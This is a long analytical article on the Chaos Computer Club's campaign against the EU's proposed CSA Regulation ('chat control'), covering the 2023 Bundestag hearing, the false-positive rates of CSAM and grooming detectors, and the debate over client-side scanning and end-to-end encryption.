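# The Chaos Computer Club's opposition to EU chat control

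## The proposed regulation and the Bundestag hearing of March 2023

The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) is a German association of hackers, people who take technology apart to learn how it works and where it fails. It has local groups across Germany and a few abroad, and it comments publicly on draft laws on computers and surveillance. Since 2022 it has campaigned against a proposed EU regulation on child sexual abuse, the CSA Regulation, which opponents call "chat control". The regulation could oblige messaging and hosting services to search users' messages and stored files for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images and videos of children being sexually abused, and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child with the aim of sexual abuse.

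The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, asked for expert opinions on the proposal. In *Statement to the Committee on Digital Affairs on the CSA Regulation*, Elina Eickstädt (2023), a computer scientist and spokesperson for the club, cited an example of what tends to happen to data after it is collected. In 2022, club members bought second-hand devices on eBay that had been used to record the biometric data of local employees in Afghanistan. The devices still held 2,600 sensitive records that could endanger those people's lives in the wrong hands.

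### From risk assessment to detection order

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), presented on 11 May 2022, would require every hosting or messaging service offered in the EU to assess the risk that people use it to spread CSAM or groom children. Messaging services include chat functions that are only a minor part of another product. Providers would then have to act against the risks they found, for example by changing their moderation or the way a function works, and report to a Coordinating Authority, an office designated by each member state. They would have to repeat the assessment at least every three years.

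If a significant risk remains, the Coordinating Authority can seek a detection order, which obliges the provider to search the service. It cannot issue the order itself, so it drafts a request, hears the provider, obtains a plan for the search and puts the case to a court or an independent administrative authority. That body issues the order if it finds evidence of a significant risk and concludes that the reasons for the order outweigh the harm to the rights of everyone affected. A risk is significant if people probably use the service for the offence "to an appreciable extent" despite the provider's countermeasures, and if there is evidence that they did so in the past 12 months. Because the test concerns the service, an order does not require suspicion of any particular user.

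An order can have three targets, and the conditions tighten as the search becomes more intrusive:

| Target | Additional conditions | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Known CSAM: copies of material already confirmed as CSAM | None | 24 months |
| New CSAM: material that no authority has confirmed yet | An earlier order for known CSAM on the same service, and a significant number of reports resulting from it (services that allow live transmission of abuse are exempt from this condition) | 24 months |
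| Grooming | Messaging services only, and only conversations in which one user is a child, here meaning under 17; the provider must consult the data protection authority first | 12 months |

Providers could choose any technology that is effective, sufficiently reliable and no more intrusive than necessary. They usually detect known images with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of a picture that still matches after small changes to the picture. Detecting new images and grooming requires machine-learning models.

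A new agency, the EU Centre, would keep the database of indicators that providers have to search for, and would offer providers free detection software. Providers would send their reports to the Centre, which would drop the obviously unfounded ones and pass the rest to national police and Europol, the EU's police agency.

Companies could already scan private messages in 2022, but no EU law required them to. The ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, forbids providers from reading messages between people. The interim regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 of July 2021, created a temporary exception for companies that wanted to look for CSAM and grooming. Quintel (2022) points out in *The Commission Proposal on Combatting Child Sexual Abuse* that the exception covers only voluntary action by a limited number of services, for at most three years.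 The regulation was originally due to expire on 3 August 2024, and the Commission wanted the permanent law to replace it.

The new draft made other changes besides compulsion. In the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 30. Sitzung* (2023), the transcript of the March 2023 hearing, Teresa Widlok of LOAD, an association for liberal internet policy, points out that the interim regulation excluded audio communication and that, under one of its recitals, it must not be interpreted as banning or weakening end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices decode a message. She finds no comparable assurance about encryption in the new draft.

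### Why the Commission wanted an obligation

Under voluntary scanning, a handful of providers make the vast majority of reports, and a significant number of others do nothing. At the hearing, a member of the right-wing AfD, quoting a Commission press release, said that a single company had made almost 95% of the reports in 2020. The panel answered that this was probably Facebook's corporate group.

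Europe also depends on the United States for its leads. American companies must report CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received over 21 million reports in 2020 and about 29 million in 2021. More than a million of the 2020 reports concerned EU member states. European police forces told the Commission in a survey that these reports were one of their most important sources. Markus Hartmann, who heads the cybercrime prosecution office of North Rhine-Westphalia, told the committee that a very large number of German cases start with a tip from outside Europe.

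This scanning depends on companies, which can stop whenever they like, and on a legal exception, which can lapse. The exception lapsed once, in 2021, and reports of abuse fell by 58%, according to a press release from the German children's rights organisation ECPAT (2026). The abuse itself presumably did not fall nearly as much. The Commission also concluded that searching people's messages affects their rights so much that the decision "cannot be left to the providers" and belongs to the legislator. Some privacy advocates might agree with that conclusion up to a point.

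The European Commission compared five options, from practical support for voluntary scanning (A) to compulsory detection of known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming (E). A duty to detect known CSAM would slow its recirculation, but the images may be years old, and finding them again seldom leads to a child who is in danger now. New material can lead to such a child, and grooming could be detected before any abuse has taken place. The Commission chose option E for these reasons. The argument is serious, but option E requires the searches that are technically hardest.

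Widlok objected that the draft promises in several places to uncover unknown victims without estimating how many there are, which leaves nothing to weigh against the intrusion. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments, first gave this one a negative opinion and then a positive one with reservations. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), an organisation that monitors laws affecting human rights online, told the committee that the Commission had ignored the board's warning about mass surveillance. The Commission says it revised the assessment and explained more clearly how the measures fit with fundamental rights.

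### Nine experts and no supporter

On 1 March 2023, the Bundestag's Committee on Digital Affairs held its public hearing on the Commission's 2022 proposal, which the Commission had not revised. According to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023), the parliamentary groups proposed seven experts. The Social Democrats (SPD), who led the government, proposed Eickstädt and Joachim Türk of the Kinderschutzbund, a child protection association. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), in opposition, proposed Hartmann and Martin Steinebach, a Fraunhofer researcher who has built detection software of all three kinds. The Greens proposed Jakubowska, the liberal FDP proposed Widlok, and the Left proposed Felix Reda of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation. The committee added the federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, and the vice-president of the federal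 IT security office, Gerhard Schabhüser.

Eickstädt spoke first and asked for outright rejection of the proposal, though she shared its aim of protecting children better. She said the Commission was planning an unprecedented surveillance infrastructure and overrated what software can do, especially in detecting unknown images and grooming. She welcomed the German government's recent insistence on protecting encrypted messages, but said unencrypted messages can be confidential too. She ended by asking whether everyone really wanted to spend millions of euros and all these experts' time on *verschlimmbessern*, a German word for making something worse by trying to improve it.

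The government had argued that it needed to support the regulation in principle to keep any influence over its content. Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, thought that threatening to reject it was more likely to give Germany influence, because the Commission has little reason to make large concessions to a state that has not threatened to refuse. By his count, with Austria, the Netherlands and Germany opposed, one more large or medium-sized country would be enough to block the law in the Council, where the member states' governments decide.

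In the second round of questions, Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP remarked that not one expert had spoken in favour of the draft. He said he had not seen that at a public hearing before, though he was fairly new to the Bundestag. None of the experts supported the draft as a whole, but several wanted to keep parts of it. Hartmann welcomed the EU Centre and the duty to report, and he was willing to let providers compare unencrypted content on their own servers with hashes of known images, but he called the package as a whole disproportionate. Türk also wanted a European centre, to end the dependence on NCMEC, and proposed extending the interim regulation to gain time. Even Widlok spoke favourably of the risk assessments.

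Supporters of the regulation thought the committee had stacked the panel against it. ECPAT's *Statement on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*, a joint statement published after the hearing, complains that nobody with a constructive attitude to the project was there, that the title "Chat Control" was alarmist and that the questions to the experts were suggestive. Some of these complaints are justified. The second question in the Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog* (2023) describes providers covertly passing on information once there is a suspicion, whereas in the Commission's text the trigger is the risk of the service, and the provider must inform its users that it is scanning. ECPAT also cites a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries in which 76% favoured automatic detection of abuse material. As ECPAT describes it, though, the question covered depictions of abuse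 but not reading conversations for signs of grooming.

The parties chose the panel, though. The CDU/CSU could have invited a supporter but chose a prosecutor and an engineer. The unanimity that impressed Funke-Kaiser is therefore poor evidence of what experts generally think, and each person's testimony has to be judged on its merits. Hartmann's carries considerable weight because he advised against the package even though his office would benefit from more leads.

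### Age checks, free software and blocked addresses

Much of the club's written statement deals with issues other than scanning, such as age checks. Under Article 4, a messaging service that finds a risk of grooming would have to "reliably identify child users", through age verification or age assessment. App stores would have the same duty, and would also have to keep children away from apps with a significant grooming risk. Eickstädt argued that this would mean age checks for everybody, because no service can rule the risk out entirely. ECPAT thought that only users of an evidently risky service would have to prove their age. The wording supports the club's reading. The duty on messaging services is triggered by "a risk", not a "significant" one, and a store that carries even one high-risk app needs to know which of its customers are children. Reda added that because messaging services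 have to identify adults to keep them away from children, and app stores have to identify children to keep them away from risky apps, everyone would have to show their age, including people who have no papers.

The club's concern is anonymity, which it considers a condition for other rights. It believes people should be able to inform themselves and argue about politics without feeling watched. When an SPD member asked whether any method of age verification left anonymous or pseudonymous use of the internet intact, Eickstädt answered only "No". ECPAT conceded that none of the existing procedures guaranteed anonymity, but thought a rough age band would be enough and mentioned that the German government was discussing a method that would collect less data. Türk, who also regarded identity checks as a red line, suggested family accounts in which parents voluntarily enter a child's age for app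 stores to read. Biometric checks, such as estimating age from a face, don't require an identity card, but they create records that people cannot change after a leak. The club used the devices from eBay to argue this point.

Free software would face a more practical problem. Eickstädt's example was Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers maintain. Its developers put their packages on a few servers, a second tier of servers copies those, and a third tier copies the second. Users can download from any copy, and no one in the project can see who has downloaded what. An age check would need a central point, which the project deliberately lacks. The check also would not work very well, because the source code is public and anyone can remove the check and recompile the program. Reda made the same point about the messenger Signal, and warned that alternative app stores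 such as F-Droid could not comply, which would leave the market to Apple and Google just after the EU had passed a law to reduce their control of it. Article 6 contains no exemption for small or volunteer-run stores. It is less clear whether a network of copied servers would count as an "app store", and Eickstädt did not address this.

Her objection to web blocking is the most clear-cut of the three. The draft would allow orders requiring internet access providers to block individual web addresses (URLs) that lead to known CSAM. A URL consists of a domain, such as the name of a file-sharing site, and a path to a particular file there. Nearly all websites now use https, which encrypts the path, so the access provider can see which domain a customer is contacting but not which file. It therefore cannot block one file and let the others through. It also cannot tell whether its customers have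 tried to open that file, although the draft makes evidence of such attempts a condition for a blocking order.

The provider would have to either break the encryption, on which online banking also relies, or block the entire domain. Reda gave the example of Dropbox, where a provider would have to block the whole service to stop access to a single file. Eickstädt cited cases in Austria where blocking had also taken down legal websites. The committee had raised the https problem in its questionnaire beforehand, and nobody at the hearing offered a solution.

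### What the club would do instead

Eickstädt's statement puts the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online services, first. In her view, the DSA already contains measures to protect children online and could solve many of the problems the Commission had raised if the authorities applied it systematically. At the hearing she added that children need very easy ways to tell someone they trust that something feels wrong. She said technology can support that, stressing the word "support", but children also have to learn that what is not acceptable offline is not acceptable online either. *Schlimmer als Stoppschilder fürs Internet*, the Chaos Computer Club's statement of 19 September 2026, makes a similar complaint about a more recent Commission draft, the "EU Kids Act", which the club says would fail to really protect children and bodes ill for a free and fair internet.

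The club also calls for investigators and for proper funding of institutions that work with children. Eickstädt quoted the Dutch police, who had told their parliament that they could hardly process the reports they already received. She added that material often stays online even after investigators find it. Hartmann agreed with this part of her case. He said law enforcement was short of resources and, in some areas, legal powers, and he considered strengthening it the milder alternative to scanning encrypted services.

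None of this would achieve what the Commission wanted from option E. The DSA forbids member states to impose general monitoring duties on online services, so stricter enforcement would bring better reporting tools and safer design, but a child whose abuser shares new pictures in a private chat would still depend on somebody reporting it. The Commission also could not have included the club's programme in this regulation. The regulation's legal basis is Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which concerns the internal market and, as Reda explained, limits the law to regulating businesses. Member states are responsible for staffing and equipping the police, and rejecting the proposal would not oblige them to hire more investigators.

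## How often the detectors would be wrong

Eickstädt's main technical objection was that the Commission overrated the detection software. Whether she was right depends on the type of detector. Steinebach, the Fraunhofer researcher, told the Bundestag committee that the draft treats the detection of known images, new images and grooming as equivalent, although their complexity and error rates differ massively. He could explain the 99.9% accuracy figure circulating at the time only by supposing that someone had applied the rate for known images to everything else.

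### What the software computes

To detect known images, the software computes a perceptual hash. *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung „Chatkontrolle“ im Ausschuss für Digitales im Deutschen Bundestag* (Steinebach, 2023) describes a simple version. The software shrinks the picture to 16 by 16 pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than the median, which gives a hash of 256 bits. The provider then compares this hash with a database of hashes of confirmed CSAM, and accepts a match even if a few bits differ so that it can recognise altered copies. Other methods count edges in parts of the image or use machine learning. Perceptual hashing systems include Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash.

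Eickstädt herself calls hash matching of known material "relatively reliable". Attackers can manipulate images so that an illegal one escapes detection or a harmless one produces a match. But hashing works well in ordinary use, and Türk of the Kinderschutzbund put the hit rate for known material close to 100%. Such material also makes up most of what companies find today. The committee heard that it accounted for about 75 to 80% of Facebook's detections.

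Detecting abuse images that nobody has confirmed yet requires a classifier, because hashes only match confirmed ones. A classifier is a machine-learning model that developers train on many images of abuse and many legal ones until it can tell them apart. The model scores how likely a new picture is to show abuse, and the provider flags everything above a chosen threshold. Steinebach expects such a model to fail on kinds of abuse image that were missing from its training. Training it on more varied abuse images helps, but the more varied they are, the more legal pictures resemble some of them. Developers also need the illegal images themselves, and he doubted that anyone wanted to give a million of them to every messenger company.

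Grooming detectors analyse the text of single messages or whole conversations, and most also produce a score. Some use a language model trained on examples. Simpler ones search for a list of typical phrases, which offenders can avoid once they know the list. Others estimate the writer's age from the text and compare it with the age the writer has given. In Steinebach's experiments, half of these estimates were off by more than 4.6 years, and the worst by 28. Such estimates might expose a 50-year-old man posing as a 13-year-old, but they can hardly distinguish a 15-year-old from a 19-year-old.

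The bigger difficulty with detecting grooming is the lack of examples, because real conversations are highly sensitive. Steinebach describes a detector built from examples on a sports forum, where an offender lures children by mentioning his private training ground. The detector may make mistakes on an animal welfare forum, where nobody would write that. Anderson (2022) makes a similar complaint in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* about a study by Patrick Brours and Halvor Kulsrud. They trained their models on sexual conversations between adults and on chats in which adults posed as children, so the data includes no real child victims. Even then, the models needed between 26 and 161 messages on average before they raised an alarm.

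### The club's arithmetic and its sources

In her written statement, Eickstädt "conservatively" assumed an error rate of 1% for new images, so that scanning a million images would produce 10,000 false positives. For grooming, she put the error rate at 5 to 10% and the traffic at roughly 10 billion text messages a day in the EU, which gives up to a billion wrongly flagged messages a day. At the hearing a week later, she instead used an error rate of 1% and a billion messages a day, which gives 10 million false reports a day.

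The multiplication is correct each time, but the daily total for messages is 100 times smaller in the hearing than in the statement, because the rate and the volume are each ten times smaller.

Eickstädt cites *ExtremeBB* (Vu, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) for the 5 to 10% error rate, but the paper does not support that figure. It describes a collection of nearly 44 million posts from 12 forums of white supremacists, "incels", pick-up artists and similar groups. The paper uses Google's Perspective software to score how toxic the posts are, but does not measure how often the software is wrong, and the collection contains no grooming conversations.

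For the 10 billion messages, she cites Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge and Edinburgh and one of the people behind ExtremeBB. He does give the rate, saying that in his experience it is difficult to get errors "significantly below 5–10%" from text alone. He bases this on his group's work on extremism, fraud and spam, and his footnote leads back to ExtremeBB. The club's two sources are therefore really one, an experienced researcher's rule of thumb about related problems.

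In an earlier Light Blue Touchpaper post, *Text mining is harder than you think*, he confuses precision with the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact illegal. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that get flagged, and precision alone is not enough to calculate it. He recalls that in 2018 his group thought it could detect hate speech with a precision of 92%, which he takes to mean "a false-alarm rate of 8%". He then applies a rate of about this size to 10 billion messages and arrives at perhaps a billion false alarms a day. But if a detector with a precision of 92% flagged a million messages, 80,000 of those flags would be wrong, however many messages it had searched.

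Anderson accuses the Commission of the reverse mistake. In an internal document of June 2022, it assumed 10% false positives and calculated them as 10% of a million true hits, about 100,000. He says the figure should be 10% of all texts, or a billion false alarms a day, which would leave each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers with 625 to check. He is right if the 10% was a false positive rate, meaning the share of innocent texts that get flagged, but the Commission's figure is about right if it meant the share of flags that are wrong.

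The same ambiguity affects a figure from the hearing. Widlok told the Bundestag committee that Microsoft reported a detection rate of 88% for its grooming-detection software, and concluded that the error rate was 12%. A detection rate of 88% would mean that the software misses 12% of grooming, but it would not measure how often the software flags innocent people. In a footnote to its proposal, the Commission explains the figure as precision, meaning that reviewers can dismiss 12 of every 100 conversations the tool flags. That would be a good result and hard to reconcile with a flood of false alarms. But the figure comes from Microsoft itself, and Anderson points out that nobody had independently assessed the company's chat-scanning tool.

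### Ten illegal images in a million

Steinebach's testimony is a better basis for the club's case than the sources the club cites. He told the committee that an average error of about 10% was realistic for unknown images. A researcher he had recently met had developed systems with the police in Brazil that had a detection rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 5%. For grooming, he said the literature spoke of error rates between 10 and 20%. His written statement gives detection rates of 80 to 90% for grooming, so the 10 to 20% may well be the share of grooming that the software misses. Only the Brazilian figures clearly separate missed material from false positives.

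They are enough for an example. Suppose people send a million images through a service and 10 of them are illegal. This number is an assumption, since nobody knows the real share. The detector finds 84% of the 10, or about 8. It also flags 5% of the 999,990 innocent images, which is about 50,000. The precision is

8.4 / (8.4 + 50,000) ≈ 0.017%,

or one illegal image in roughly 6,000 flagged ones. The result depends heavily on how rare the illegal images are and on the false positive rate. The table varies both and keeps the detection rate at 84%.

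| A million images | Illegal images | False positive rate | Illegal images found | Innocent images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 5% | 8.4 | 50,000 | 0.017% |
| Illegal images 100 times as common | 1,000 | 5% | 840 | 49,950 | 1.7% |
| Fewer false alarms | 10 | 0.1% | 8.4 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Hardly any false alarms | 10 | 0.001% | 8.4 | 10 | 46% |
| A suspect's hard drive | 100,000 | 5% | 84,000 | 45,000 | 65% |

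The prosecutor Hartmann likes this software but opposed the Commission's use of it. His office has worked with AI since 2017 and has developed a tool called Aira for investigators. He told the committee that AI is very good at testing an existing suspicion but unsuitable for creating one, because even a single-digit false positive rate would bring far too many people to the authorities' attention. A detector's flags can be mostly right on a drive that police have seized for a reason, where one image in ten may be illegal, but almost all wrong when the same detector scans everybody's holiday pictures, where illegal images are much rarer.

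For new images, the club's assumption of 1% therefore favored the Commission. At the Brazilian rate, a million images would produce five times as many false positives as Eickstädt calculated.

### Higher thresholds and smaller searches

A provider can reduce the 5% false-positive rate by raising the threshold, so that the software flags only the images it scores highest, but the software will then miss more illegal images. Steinebach said one could push false positives down to perhaps one in a thousand, but the detection rate might then be only one or two in a thousand. Taken literally, this is too pessimistic, because a detector that flags one in a thousand innocent images and one in a thousand illegal ones does no better than picking images at random. A model that detects 84% of illegal images with 5% false positives should keep some of its advantage at a stricter setting, but Steinebach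 did not say how much. The table's rows with few false alarms are optimistic, because they assume that a stricter threshold does not lower the detection rate.

Anderson says a message filter needs a false positive rate of at most 0.01% to be deployable and 0.001% to be effective. Even at 0.001%, 100,000 of the EU's 10 billion daily messages would go to moderators by mistake. Britain's National Crime Agency needs 200 staff to sort through about that many alerts in a year.

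However, the figure of 10 billion, which counts all the texts in Europe, is too large for a grooming search, because an order would cover only conversations on one service that involve a child. On one of the biggest messengers, that could still be a great many messages. If the software needs dozens of messages to assess a conversation, one should multiply its error rate by the number of conversations rather than messages.

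Not every flag leads to a police report. As Eickstädt acknowledges, large companies already employ moderators who check the results first, and the EU Centre would check them again. These checks reduce the number of wrong reports, but they also show private messages to strangers. Steinebach expects that reviewers who see mostly false alarms will tire and make mistakes.

He discusses a way to need fewer reviewers, in which the software would count flags for each user and report nothing until the count reached a limit. With a false positive rate of one in a thousand and a limit of 10, someone who receives 10,000 innocent messages still has a better than even chance of being reported, because those messages would produce 10 false alarms on average. Raising the limit to 20 would reduce the chance to about 0.3% if errors occurred at random. But a person who sends a single picture of new abuse would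 never reach the limit.

False alarms are not spread evenly across users, though. Steinebach told the Bundestag committee that somebody who regularly looks at legal erotic pictures of 20-year-olds will set off far more of them than somebody who looks at landscapes, and that photographers of children's birthday parties might also have higher rates. A counter mostly protects people who set off few false alarms anyway, and it eventually reports the photographer. An average error rate does not show that the burden could be light for most users and heavy for a few who have done nothing wrong.

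Even a detector that correctly identified what was in every picture would produce some false positives. Anderson describes a father who photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for a picture. After his phone uploaded it, Google classified it as abuse and suspended his accounts. The police cleared him. The software had probably identified what was in the picture correctly, but it could not determine why he had taken it.

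### What reaches the police

Figures from existing scanning fall between the club's alarming arithmetic and a more reassuring claim of 99.9%. The Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed 852 (about 20%) as CSAM and classed 471 (about 11%) as false positives, according to what they told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, whose inquiry Eickstädt cites. The other 2,869 fell into neither group. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found just under half irrelevant under German criminal law.

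The Irish police counted false positives among the reports they received. Opponents like to present such numbers as the scanners' error rate, but calculating a false positive rate would require the number of innocent messages that companies had scanned, which must be vastly larger. Moderators remove some mistakes before reports reach the police, while company lawyers may prefer to report doubtful cases. Anderson thinks firms have an incentive to report everything, however marginal, to protect themselves from liability. Police may also be unable to act on an accurate report, because the picture is legal in their country or because they cannot identify the user. Most of these reports come from matching known images, so they provide little evidence about classifiers for new images or grooming.

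Anderson cites British figures that trace reports through to arrests and interviews. They come from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at the intelligence agency GCHQ and its cybersecurity arm. In one year, NCMEC sent the National Crime Agency 102,842 reports, and the agency referred 20,038 of them to local police. Police arrested or interviewed over 6,500 suspects and "safeguarded" over 8,500 children, though Anderson notes that "safeguarded" can mean anything from taking a child into care to cautioning a parent. Several thousand suspects are still a substantial result, and the useful reports have value even if they are a small share of the total. But the figures show how much sorting the present system requires, even before any duty to search for new images or grooming.

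The Commission has to evaluate the interim regulation, so it should have produced better data. In November 2025, it sent the Council its findings in the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party MEP and long-standing opponent of the scanning, quotes the Commission in his *Chat control evaluation report* as conceding that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. He also reads the Commission's report as showing significant error rates and no link between mass scanning and convictions. Missing data do not prove that scanning fails, but after four years of voluntary scanning, it is reasonable to expect the Commission to know how well the practice works if it wants to make it compulsory.

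### Could a chatbot spot grooming?

At the hearing, three months after ChatGPT's release, Steffen Janich of the AfD asked Eickstädt whether such software could be trained to monitor private chats and recognise adults' approaches to children. She passed the question to Steinebach, who knew the data better. He replied that ChatGPT was designed to produce text, not to detect anything, and would surely get one in ten questions wrong. He feared that this technology would not solve the problem either.

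This answer is now out of date. The distinction he drew has not held up, because one can give a language model a conversation and ask it to rate the likelihood of grooming, which makes it a classifier. His figure of one in ten was a guess about an early chatbot and can't be applied to the far more capable models of 2026. Anderson's remark in 2022 that newer language models were not significantly better at finding hate speech than those of 2018 can't be applied to them either. A model that follows a long conversation, in several languages, can use much of the context that Eickstädt complained was missing.

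A grooming detector would still have to be tested on rare events. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below Anderson's 0.001%, one would have to run it on about 300,000 innocent conversations without a false alarm. These would have to resemble real private chats, including those of flirting teenagers and worried parents, and few people would volunteer theirs. Measuring how much grooming the detector misses would take real grooming conversations, which are as scarce for testing as for training. Data for image detectors is similarly scarce. In a later post on Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson describes how the British research project Rephrain evaluated five government-funded scanning prototypes. Only one of the teams had access to real CSAM for training or testing.

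## Client-side scanning and end-to-end encryption

Even an accurate detector needs an unencrypted picture. WhatsApp and Signal cannot supply one from their servers because they use end-to-end encryption. The Commission's draft still covered such services and let providers choose the technology, but they have few options. Schabhüser of the federal IT security office told the Bundestag committee that nobody can break properly implemented encryption, so the only option is to act before the data is encrypted or after it is decrypted. The prosecutor Hartmann pointed out that this means acting on users' own devices.

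### One photo, with and without a scanner

Suppose Anna sends Ben a holiday photo over an encrypted messenger. Her phone encrypts the photo so that only Ben's phone can decrypt it. The provider's server receives unreadable data and passes it on. Someone who breaks into the server may learn that Anna wrote to Ben, but cannot view the photo.

Client-side scanning adds a check on Anna's phone before her photo is encrypted. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an analysis by 14 security researchers, describes how it would work. A body such as NCMEC, or in the EU the planned EU Centre, supplies a list of hashes, which the provider installs on everyone's phone with an ordinary software update. When Anna presses "send", her phone computes the photo's hash and looks for it in the list. If there is no match, the phone encrypts and sends the photo as before. If there is a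 match, the phone alerts the provider. The provider's server will probably run a second automatic check before a moderator looks at the picture and decides whether to report it. To search for images not yet on the list, the phone would run a classifier instead. Ben's phone could also run the same check after decrypting the photo.

The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, distinguishes between comparing fingerprints on the device and comparing them on a remote server while the content stays on the device. Eickstädt found the server version in the Commission's impact assessment, under the name "on-device full hashing with matching at server". Anna's phone would compute the complete hash and send it to a server that holds the database. Keeping the database off the phone prevents offenders from extracting it and testing which of their pictures are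 in it.

The disadvantage is that the server receives a hash of every photo Anna sends. Without further protection, the server could use the hash to recognise any picture it already has, such as a protest leaflet. The simple hash Steinebach described is in effect a tiny black-and-white copy of the photo.

### The club's two conditions

Eickstädt's statement sets two conditions for trustworthy communication. The user's device must be uncompromised and must not send content to third parties. The encryption must be secure enough that users do not have to trust internet providers or anyone else on the network.

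Client-side scanning can meet the condition about encryption because the cipher stays the same, nobody receives an extra key, and someone who intercepts the message between the two phones still cannot read it. But it violates the condition about the device because if the software finds a match, rightly or wrongly, Anna's phone sends a moderator a picture that she meant only for Ben. For Eickstädt, the principle of end-to-end encryption is that users decide who can see what they send, and a scanner overrides that decision before the encryption starts. Hartmann, whose office also helps protect critical infrastructure, told the committee that compromised encryption amounts to no encryption.

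Abelson and colleagues call client-side scanning bulk interception, "albeit automated and distributed", because it searches everybody without a warrant or suspicion. They consider it more invasive than older proposals to weaken encryption, which would have exposed only communications. A scanner on the phone could also search notes and pictures that the owner never meant to send.

Supporters do not dispute that client-side scanning checks content before it is encrypted. They say, correctly, that the encryption itself remains untouched, and they argue that it was never meant to protect content before that point. The club's concern is the confidentiality that people use encryption to get, which is lost if a stranger has already seen a picture from someone's phone, even when the encryption works perfectly.

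### New openings for attackers

Eickstädt warned that a scanner may make phones more vulnerable to "zero-day exploits", attacks through flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. The attacker could be someone close to the user, so victims of abuse need a secure device more than most people. Abelson and colleagues give the example of a woman planning to leave a violent male partner. Such men often install spyware on the family's phones, and most threats to children also come from people they know.

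Neither source explains how a violent partner would exploit the scanner. If he can get hold of the phone, installing spyware is probably easier. Child Safety in Europe's *Balancing Cybersecurity, Privacy and Child Protection in detecting Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), an advocacy paper in favour of scanning, makes a similar argument about attackers in general. That argument is less convincing for criminals and foreign states, which could reach millions of phones through one flaw in a shared scanner. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a messenger popular with drug dealers, by compromising the server that delivered its updates. A scanner's list of hashes would reach phones in much the same way as those updates.

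A CDU/CSU member asked Schabhüser whether client-side scanning could let malicious third parties into phones and laptops. He replied that it would enlarge the attack surface by making the systems more complex, though he could not say by how much. He could also imagine attacks that changed the scan's result. Child Safety in Europe calls the likelihood of most such risks "extremely low in practice" but gives no figures. The club is therefore right that scanning adds risk, but nobody in this dispute has measured how much.

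### Who controls the list, and who writes the software

The database could be misused without any hacking because, as Eickstädt pointed out, whoever administers it decides which images the software flags. Users could not check the database, because a hash does not show which picture it came from and publishing the pictures would be a crime. Jakubowska told the committee that the Chinese government had made companies install filters, supposedly against copyright infringement, and then used them to find and remove political criticism. Kelber, the data protection commissioner, expected providers to build one product for the whole world, which would give authoritarian states a ready-made scanner and let them point to Europe's example.

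The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that maintains such a list, has at least two people review each image and accepts only images that are criminal under British law. These checks protect against mistakes and a single dishonest employee, but not against a parliament deciding that the list should cover something else.

The club also fears dependence on a few suppliers. Small providers would have to carry out detection orders too, but could not afford to develop the technology. Eickstädt doubted that the EU Centre could solve this, because it would only publish a list of suitable technologies. The draft offers more than that, since the Centre would also provide free software, which would solve the problem of cost. But many services would then run the same few programs and share their flaws. The suppliers also have an interest in the law. According to heise's *Missing Link*,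 the Commission insisted that Thorn, an American foundation that sells detection software, had only contributed expertise, but the EU Ombudsman found that Thorn and the Commission had also discussed the business strategy for Thorn's products.

### Apple's plan

Apple tried to solve several of these problems with cryptography. In August 2021 it proposed to check photos on the phone for known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage. The design used private set intersection, a method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Users would not have seen the database, and Apple would not have learned about photos that did not match. Anyone who objected could have avoided the scan by not backing up their photos to iCloud.

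*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) recounts that the objections mostly concerned the database. Hackers or governments could have got Apple or NCMEC to add other hashes, for example to target a particular community. Apple dropped the plan and explained in August 2023 that it could not have carried it out "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

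Eickstädt cites Apple's retreat as evidence for her case. IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) instead attributes the retreat to negative feedback from privacy groups and argues that the design still proves that blocking CSAM securely is feasible. The cryptography may well have worked, but Apple said it doubted whether anyone could deploy it safely. Apple knew its own system better than the IWF did, although it also had customers to placate.

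### Blocking instead of reporting

The IWF's own proposal, which it calls "upload prevention", is more modest than the Commission's. Before encrypting a file, the phone compares it with a list of known CSAM and blocks the upload if there is a match. The phone reports nothing, and no moderator sees the picture.

This answers much of the club's objection, because no content reaches a third party if the whole list is on the phone. The IWF also allows for versions in which the phone sends a protected query to a server, or in which the list is split between the phone and a server. Abelson and colleagues had considered software that only stops or warns the user, and said their analysis held no matter whom the system notified. That is too broad, because a scanner that notifies nobody does not expose Anna's pictures. But she still has software on her phone that she did not ask for, with a list she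 cannot inspect, and an update could add reporting later.

Upload prevention would also not do much of what the Commission wanted. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of information law, told heise that it would not stop new material or involve the police. The International Justice Mission, which backs the proposal, told heise that it had brought more than 1,300 victims to safety, but heise attributes this to the existing reports, and upload prevention would produce no reports. An offender whose picture was blocked would also learn that it is on the list, and could keep altering it until the phone let it through.

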